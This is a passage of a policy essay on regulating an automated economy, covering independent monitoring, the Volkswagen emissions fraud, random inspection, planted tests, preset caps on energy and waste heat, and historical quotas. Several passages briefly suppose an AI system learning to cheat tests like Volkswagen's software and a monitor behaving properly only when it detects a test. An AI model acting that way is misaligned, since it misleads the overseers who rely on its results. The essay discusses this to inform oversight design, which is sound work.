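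UNEP's five methane-detection models have a similar weakness to language models that answer exam questions, though the tasks are very different. The five models share one design and were trained on the same labelled images, so combining them reduces random mistakes but doesn't help detect a kind of leak that was absent from those images. The developers anticipated a related problem and withheld each image's location from the models, in case they memorised the sites of old leaks and missed new ones.

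Human programmers share blind spots too. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote software for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Checking AI with other AI may also become harder, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

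### The Volkswagen fraud

Volkswagen showed that software can help cars pass official emissions tests while their pollution on the road stays high. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when they were being tested in a laboratory. During a test, the car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers, and the car follows a standard pattern of speeds. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected these signs and turned them down when the car was on the road.

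In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the boots of three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid them less than $100,000 for the work and had hoped to show that diesels sold in America were clean. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed tests in the state's laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

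The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update, but the state's own tests showed little improvement. In September 2015, when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models, the company admitted the deception. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The fraud had lasted about seven years, in which an industry that doubled annually would have grown 128-fold. Even in the 16 months between the engineers' report and the confession, it would have grown to two and a half times its size. Better instruments alone would not have helped, because the European Commission's research centre had used similar ones by 2011 and found that diesel cars' emissions on the road were far above the limits, but regulators did not find out why.

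Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the cheating software. An AI system rewarded for passing a test might learn to cheat in the same way without anyone asking it to, as in Christiano's account of training. The Volkswagen case is encouraging in one respect, because a few outsiders with a small grant caught a huge company. They could do so because anyone can rent a car and drive it on a public road, but the owner of an automated factory could refuse to let outsiders in.

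### Separate sensors and human sampling

Building sensors separately, with different designs, suppliers and software, makes it less likely that one fault or one dishonest system corrupts them all. Methane monitoring already has some of this variety. Several governments' satellites watch the same oil fields as Tanager-2, which was launched in October 2026 for a philanthropically funded partnership led by the non-profit Carbon Mapper, according to Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026).

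Maintaining a variety of monitoring systems is expensive, and small organisations cannot afford many failures. The Environmental Defense Fund's MethaneSAT cost $88 million and lost contact with the ground in June 2025, after 15 months in orbit. Separately owned satellites may also not be independent, because they may use the same detector chips or feed the same AI model. An automated economy would make this worse if a few factories built nearly all the world's electronics.

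Physical sampling by people avoids much of that supply chain. If 1% of factories secretly exceed a limit, inspectors who visit 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one violator. This holds whether there are 10,000 factories or ten million, so the number of inspectors does not have to double each year. The inspectors need a legal right to enter without warning and instruments they can test against a known sample.

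Random visits are poor at finding rare harms. If one factory in a million emits something deadly, inspectors would have to make about three million visits for a 95% chance of finding one. Air samples cover more ground, because the wind mixes emissions from many factories, but a laboratory finds only the chemicals it tests for. Storing air partly solves this, because the samples can be tested later for other chemicals. Australian scientists have kept tanks of clean air from Cape Grim in Tasmania since 1978, and in 2014 Johannes Laube and colleagues used the archive to trace four ozone-depleting gases that nobody had previously noticed in the atmosphere. Storing air is cheap, but finding those gases still took decades.

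### Rivals, planted tests and practice

Independent institutions can expose each other's mistakes. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began to publish hourly air pollution readings from a monitor on its roof, which were often worse than the official figures. The economists Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze later found that fine-particle pollution fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in cities where American embassies installed monitors. The monitors cost very little, but they depended on the goodwill of one government, and in March 2025 the State Department stopped publishing the readings to save money.

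California and the federal government are a current example of such rivalry. The state is doubling its satellite coverage, while the federal government plans to drop the rule that oil and gas companies must investigate large leaks reported by certified outside groups, according to Newsroom America. California can still find leaks elsewhere in the country but cannot make anyone there fix them. And if rival governments all want faster growth, none has much reason to publish figures that would slow it down.

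Who pays the inspector also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles when 59% actually did. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which the state assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

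Planted test cases check the whole chain from sensor to report. Somebody releases a known amount of gas, or inserts a false emergency into the data, to see whether the alarm sounds. These tests also keep people alert. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who watch a reliable monitor for years also rarely have anything to find, and planted cases give them more.

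These tests take time and money, and the organisers have to keep them secret from the system they are testing. The Arizona experiment needed a year of releases timed to passing satellites. A monitor that can recognise a test may work properly only during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, so planted cases have to resemble real ones closely. The organisers also can't plant harms that nobody has thought of, and releasing a dangerous pollutant as a test could itself damage the environment.

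All of these safeguards need competent people. The US Naval Academy largely stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam satellite navigation. An environmental agency could likewise have its staff analyse some samples from start to finish without AI, and sometimes run the whole network by hand for a day. This would look wasteful in years when the machines were right, so it would be an easy target for budget cuts. It would also preserve only the skills that staff practised, and staff trained on today's factories might not understand what an automated economy was building ten years later.

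## Setting caps in advance instead of reacting

Better monitoring and faster enforcement shorten the response delay, but a society can also put most of its response in place in advance. It can do this with a preset cap, a limit on resource use or emissions that lawmakers set before anyone has observed harm. Whether a society needs one depends on how early it would otherwise have to act.

### The trigger level

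If a pressure doubles every T years and people take R years to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) before it stops. To stop it at the danger level, they have to begin when it reaches the trigger level:

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−R/T)

Suppose the response takes five years. If a pressure doubles every 20 years, it goes through a quarter of a doubling in that time, so people can wait until it reaches 84% of the danger level before responding. If it doubles every year, it goes through five doublings, and they have to begin at about 3%. If it doubles every two months, it goes through 30 doublings, and they have to begin at less than a billionth of the danger level.

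| Doubling time | Trigger level, two-year response | Five-year response | Eleven-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 93% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 years | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 year | 25% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2 months | 0.02% | less than a billionth | practically zero |

The danger level for waste heat, 15 watts per square metre, is about 7,650 terawatts for the whole planet. If the industry doubled every two months and a response took five years, people would have to start acting when the industry released 7 megawatts of heat, about as much as a small data center. No instrument could detect planetary harm from that, so only a limit already in force could stop the growth in time.

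If waste heat doubles every year, a response that takes five years has to begin by the time waste heat reaches 0.47 watts per square metre, about 13 times today's level. A response that takes eleven years would have to begin at 0.007 watts per square metre, a level the world passed around the middle of the last century.

A preset cap removes most of the delay, because people have already chosen a quantity to measure and agreed on a limit. They still have to detect a violation and stop it. If that takes one month, an industry that doubles every two months grows by 41%, so a cap at 70% of the danger level would be low enough. If it takes six months, about as long as the NAACP needed to get past the motions to dismiss its case against xAI, the industry grows eightfold, and the cap would have to be at about 12% of the danger level.

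### What to cap, and how high

A cap can apply to the harmful thing itself, such as heat or a pollutant, or to something that causes it.

| Cap on | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Meters, fuel sales, satellite images of power plants | Treats solar and nuclear energy alike, though solar panels can add much less heat |
| Waste heat | Calculation from energy use and type of power plant | Ignores every other harm |
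| Land | Satellite images | Ignores what factories release |
| Emissions | Air samples, monitors at factories | Covers only the pollutants on the list |
| Number of machines | Factory output, permits | Owners can build bigger or faster machines |

Energy is probably the best general quantity to cap, because every machine needs it and large power stations are hard to hide. An energy cap would also roughly limit pollutants that nobody has identified yet, but it would do little about a small factory that makes a very harmful chemical.

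A limit on tonnage would help with new chemicals. If a law had held every untested gas to 10,000 tonnes a year, CFC-11 emissions in 1974 would have been at most 3% of their actual level, without anyone having to know what the gas would do. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, applies a weak version of this idea by requiring companies to supply more safety data as they pass 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes of a substance a year.

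A cap can be far below the danger level and still leave a lot of room for growth. A cap of one watt of waste heat per square metre would be a fifteenth of the danger level, but it would allow 510 terawatts of energy use, 27 times the world's present supply. That much heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.8°C. If that is too much on top of the warming from carbon dioxide, a cap of a quarter of a watt would still allow energy use to grow almost sevenfold. Supplying all 510 terawatts with solar panels would take about 14 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Antarctica, so a solar economy would need a cap on land as well.

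### Permits or taxes

A government can issue a fixed number of permits, or it can tax each unit of energy or pollution and let companies decide how much to use. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each method is better. The choice matters because regulators don't know exactly what it costs companies to cut back. With full information, they could normally set a tax that produced the same quantity as any given number of permits. Without it, they can use permits to fix the total, but the cost to companies is uncertain. A tax sets the price per unit but doesn't guarantee the total.

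For small errors, Weitzman's result is

advantage of taxes = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of cutting one more unit. C″ is how steeply that cost rises as companies cut more, and B″, which is negative, measures how quickly the benefit of cutting one more unit falls. If C″ is 1, a B″ of −0.2 gives a result of 0.4σ², so taxes are better, while a B″ of −5 gives −2σ², so permits are better.

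Permits are therefore better when a small error in the amount does a lot of damage. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government should order that number directly, because offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be disastrous.

The danger level for habitability is an extreme case of this. The costs of cutting back would also be unusually hard to estimate in an automated economy, because its technology and profits would change every few months. A tax that was high enough in January might be far too low by December.

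Many economists prefer taxes to caps for carbon dioxide today because one year's emissions barely change the accumulated total. Fast growth weakens this argument. If emissions double every year, each year adds as much as all previous years combined.

Taxes do have one clear advantage, which is that a single price automatically leads the producers who can cut back cheaply to do most of the cutting. This advantage grows with the number of independent producers. Tradable permits keep much of it while holding the total fixed, since companies that can cut back cheaply sell their spare permits to the rest.

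Trading can also cause problems. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones if the things they regulate are not perfect substitutes. Heat in one place is a poor substitute for heat in another. If one valley's factories bought most of the world's heat permits, its people could die while the planetary total remained safe. The paper also suggests that companies should be able to save permits for later if a pollutant accumulates. That would be dangerous with heat, because companies could save permits for years and use them all at once.

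### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 a group of 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed limits for the whole Earth, which they called planetary boundaries. The nine boundaries cover climate change, the living world, land use, fresh water, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, ocean acidity, airborne particles, the ozone layer and "novel entities", mainly synthetic chemicals and plastics.

Each boundary marks the start of a zone of increasing risk. Katherine Richardson, one of the framework's main scientists, compares crossing one to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. Carbon dioxide passed its limit of 350 parts per million in 1987 and is now at 426 (Thompson, 2026, *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*).

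The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's annual *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. The count was three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) places climate, the living world, nutrients and novel entities in the high-risk zone. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that only ozone and airborne particles have improved over the past decade.

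Critics have attacked the numbers from the start. In an editorial published with the original paper and quoted by Discover magazine, *Nature* called most of the exact values arbitrary. In Scientific American's *Walking the Line*, the environmental researcher Linus Blomqvist argued that arbitrary boundaries can be "dangerously misleading" for local and regional decisions. In 2017, José Montoya and colleagues objected that the framework assumes tipping points, beyond which nature changes abruptly, and that there is no evidence of one in biodiversity.

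Rockström, Richardson and Will Steffen replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017) that a boundary is not a tipping point. They assume that most of the nine processes, including biodiversity loss, have no single global threshold. Where there is evidence of a threshold, they set the boundary short of it.

This answers Montoya but makes the charge of arbitrariness harder to rebut. The biodiversity boundary is ten extinctions per million species a year, and without a threshold there is no natural reason to choose ten rather than 20. An arbitrary limit can still be useful, as speed limits are, and an error of a factor of two is only one doubling. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) instead criticise talk of tipping points for conveying urgency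 without giving people a useful basis for action.

The boundary for novel entities is the most relevant to unfamiliar pollutants but the least practical. Its designers set it at zero for any substance that nobody has fully assessed. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Jahnke, Bai and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the framework's own team, calls zero unattainable and undesirable because people depend on so many of these substances. It proposes tolerating some uncertainty and tracking how much of these substances industry produces, how much builds up in the environment, and what damage they do. For an economy that doubles every year, production is the most important to track because buildup and damage show up later.

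Planetary boundaries could serve as early trigger levels. If the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air doubled every year, the total concentration would take almost six years to rise from the boundary of 350 parts per million to the 4,400 that would warm the planet by 12°C. That is enough time for a five-year response but not for an eleven-year one.

But no law requires anyone to act when the world crosses a boundary, and carbon dioxide has kept rising in the almost 40 years since it passed 350 parts per million. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an online companion to the Potsdam report, cites the healing ozone layer as proof that people can defend such limits, but in that case governments had a treaty with binding cuts.

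### How real caps have performed

The European Union's emissions trading system has capped carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. Companies have to hand in one permit for every tonne they emit. For the trial period of 2005–2007, governments relied heavily on companies' own estimates and issued too many permits. When the first verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006, the price of a permit fell within weeks from about €30 to less than half that, and by the end of 2007 it was a few cents.

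The next cap was also too loose, this time because the recession of 2008 reduced industrial output. By 2013 companies held about two billion spare permits, roughly a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen below €5. The EU did not start a reserve that automatically takes surplus permits off the market until 2019. The price passed €100 in early 2023.

Even so, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level by 2024. Cheaper renewable energy and the recession account for part of this drop. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the trading system itself had prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or almost 4% of the EU's total, although permits were cheap for most of that time.

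Fishing quotas have a mixed record. In 2008 Christopher Costello and colleagues compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those where each boat or company owned a share of the total quota were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Without such shares, a cap on the total catch encourages boats to race to catch fish before the cap is reached. In Alaska the halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year by the early 1990s. After boats received individual shares in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

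A quota does not protect fish if ministers set it too high. Canadian government scientists at first overestimated the stock of cod off Newfoundland. In 1989 they advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the government worried about jobs and allowed 235,000. In 1992 the stock collapsed and the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The fishery stayed mostly closed for 32 years. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that European ministers also set quotas above scientific advice, by an average of 20% between 2001 and 2015.

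A quota also works badly if nobody knows how many fish there are. In a later paper discussed by Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), Weitzman finds that taxes are better in this case. If there are fewer fish than expected, boats with a fixed quota take a larger share of them. With a tax, boats stop fishing once the remaining fish are too hard to catch at a profit. An automated economy that pumped water from poorly mapped aquifers would pose the same problem.

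Antarctic whaling quotas failed almost completely. After the Second World War, governments set a limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The unit was based on oil yield, so whalers could fill most of the quota with fin whales and still kill every blue whale they met. In the 1962–63 season the quota was 15,000 units, but fleets caught only about 11,300 because they could not find enough whales.

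Trevor Branch and colleagues estimate that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 in 1905 to about 360 in 1973. Whalers had killed most of them before the quota existed, but the quota did very little to protect the rest. The Soviet Union also cheated, reporting 2,710 humpbacks killed in the southern hemisphere between 1948 and 1973 when it had killed more than 48,000. International observers did not join the fleets until 1972.

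A ban on commercial whaling has worked much better. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982, and the humpbacks that breed off Brazil have since recovered to about 25,000, from a low of a few hundred in the 1950s.

### Who may raise a cap

Some of the governments that voted on whaling quotas owned or supported the fleets. Any member could also file an objection to a decision and ignore it. Canadian and European fisheries ministers had to think about voters in fishing towns.

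Weitzman writes in a footnote that if a government agency sets pollution taxes while the legislature sets quantities, the taxes will be more flexible, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests. Legislatures can be flexible too. The US Congress has raised or otherwise changed its own limit on federal debt about 80 times since 1960.

One remedy is to make a cap harder to raise than to lower. The whaling commission needed a three-quarters majority to change a quota in either direction, so a minority could block the cuts that scientists wanted. A better rule for an automated economy would require a large majority and published evidence to raise the cap, but only a simple majority to lower it. Some reductions could be automatic, as with the EU's permit reserve.

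### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent plan to slow automated industry is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published as a recommendation in July 2026. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to give the world more time to prepare.

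The agreement also confines AI-run industry to special zones that other participating countries can monitor, and companies trade a limited number of permits for robots and computing. Under the plan, production of both can still grow fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, instead describe a limit of one doubling a year. In the scenario, the United States has permits for 80 million robots in 2032, and each costs around $200,000.

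These limits would not protect the planet for long. The scenario includes economic growth of about 85% a year, or a doubling every 13 or 14 months. If the world's energy use grew that fast for seven years without any solar power, waste heat would reach about 2.7 watts per square metre, more than 70 times today's level. Plan A is meant to keep AI under control and spread its benefits, so a cap to protect habitability would have to be a separate rule.

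The plan does commit governments to act at a stated threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that people might secretly train AI on ordinary consumer chips if there were enough of them. If production were forecast to reach about twice its current level, governments would cap it, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both, without waiting for misuse.

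Other proposals are narrower:

- *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit the computing that companies use to run AI, in order to cut emissions and reward efficient smaller companies and academics.
- Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes a tax on company shares that would start when an index of job disruption passed a set level. Legislators would pass the law before the jobs disappeared.
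- OpenAI called for taxes on robots in April 2026, as Quartz's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (2026) reports. Its paper also proposes safety nets that start automatically, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).
- Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) includes "brakes" to gain time as AI changes people's work.

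None of these would limit the total size of automated industry. Zhu and Zhu's proposed planetary boundary for AI's waste heat comes closer, but it has no means of enforcement.

### Ignorance and cheating

People who set a cap before seeing any harm may set it too high, so that it fails as the whaling quotas did, or too low, so that people lose houses, medicines and other goods they could safely have had. That loss is serious, especially for the poor, and supporters of caps should not dismiss it.

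A cap on heat seems to require little sacrifice. Based on Binder's estimate of the output needed, a limit of one watt per square metre would probably leave enough energy to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, even if machines became no more efficient. A cap above the danger level is also harder to correct than one set too low, because people may not survive to correct it. If the cap is half what it should be, an economy that doubles annually can catch up within a year of the correction.

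Ignorance is a bigger problem for unfamiliar pollutants, because nobody can name a safe amount of an unstudied substance. Tonnage limits on untested substances would help, but they would also delay useful materials, such as a new battery material that might replace a dirtier one.

A cap also needs verification. Kokotajlo argues that verification is feasible for AI because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. He expects the equipment for checking these centers to cost less than $10 billion at first and to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Robots would be harder to count, since they can move and countries would disagree about what qualifies as a robot. Power stations are much easier to check if inspectors have independent measurements.

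The rules should not give credits for things nobody can observe. Carbon offsets let a company emit more if it pays for cuts elsewhere, and the buyer has to trust that those cuts would not have happened anyway. In October 2025 PIK publicised a warning, made in a *Nature* commentary, that low-quality offsets were undermining carbon markets.

### "Someone would say yes"

Binder thinks regulation will slow an industrial explosion but that stopping one entirely would be very hard. If one American state bans the robots, companies will build in a neighboring one. If the United States refuses them and China does not, China will soon have far more industry. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even if both countries refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. He writes that the temptation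 would never go away and that someone would give in to it.

Past experience partly supports his argument. Bitcoin miners left China for countries that would take them, and xAI moved its turbines across a state border. The argument applies most strongly to a cap that one country adopts alone.

It is weaker against a cap that the largest economies share. A country with 1% of the world's industry would need six or seven doublings to match the world's current total. If that took six or seven years, the others would have time to cut off its supply of chips and machine tools. The country would get there sooner if foreign investors moved their factories there, so the large economies would have to restrict their own companies too. Members of the Montreal Protocol made a similar threat by agreeing not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

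A country that overheated the planet would also harm itself. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI, which he thinks is much more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are. Rivals therefore share an interest in preventing overheating, but that may not be enough to restrain them, because the country that grows first gets the factories and weapons years before anyone suffers from the heat.

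The hardest part would be dividing the total among countries. A cap based on population would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while a cap based on existing numbers would preserve it. A generous cap would only postpone this dispute, since countries could race until they reached it and would then have to divide it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%.

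Faster growth also makes cheating more rewarding. In six months of hidden growth, a country's industry expands by 41% if it doubles every year, but becomes eight times as large if it doubles every two months.

### Fixed caps, loosening caps and faster reactions

Regulators could start with a low cap and raise it as evidence arrives. Suppose they let energy use double, hold it there for five years while scientists look for harm, and then let it double again. Energy use would double every five years, or grow by about 15% a year, several times today's rate. It would reach one watt per square metre in about 24 years, compared with less than five years if it doubled annually.

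A five-year wait is reasonable for heat, because the upper ocean would by then have reached roughly 60% of its eventual warming. It would be far too short for a chemical that causes cancer after decades, as asbestos does.

| | Fixed cap | Cap that loosens with evidence | Faster reactive regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| While people argue about the evidence | Growth stops at the cap | Growth stops at the current level | Growth continues |
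| If people misjudge the danger level | Too high a cap fails; too low a cap wastes benefits until someone changes it | Each step risks at most one doubling | They may start too late |
| Doubling every 20 years | Works, but may be needlessly strict | Works | Usually works |
| Doubling every year | Works if large countries take part | Works if large countries take part | Works only with early detection and a response of a few years |
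| Doubling every two months | Works only if enforcers stop breaches within weeks | The same | Fails unless detection and enforcement take weeks |

Reactive regulation has the fewest drawbacks when growth is slow, and regulators will always need it for harms they did not foresee. When industry doubles every year or faster, it is safer to set a cap in advance and loosen it over time, because disagreement then delays growth rather than the response to harm. Anyone who wants to build more has to persuade the regulators, and the limit stays where it is if a study is unfinished or a vote is blocked.

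A loosening cap works well only for harms that depend on the current rate, such as heat. Carbon dioxide would keep accumulating during each five-year wait, so it needs a cap on the total as well. Companies could also lobby for a higher limit at every scheduled review, and their best argument would be five years of apparently harmless growth.
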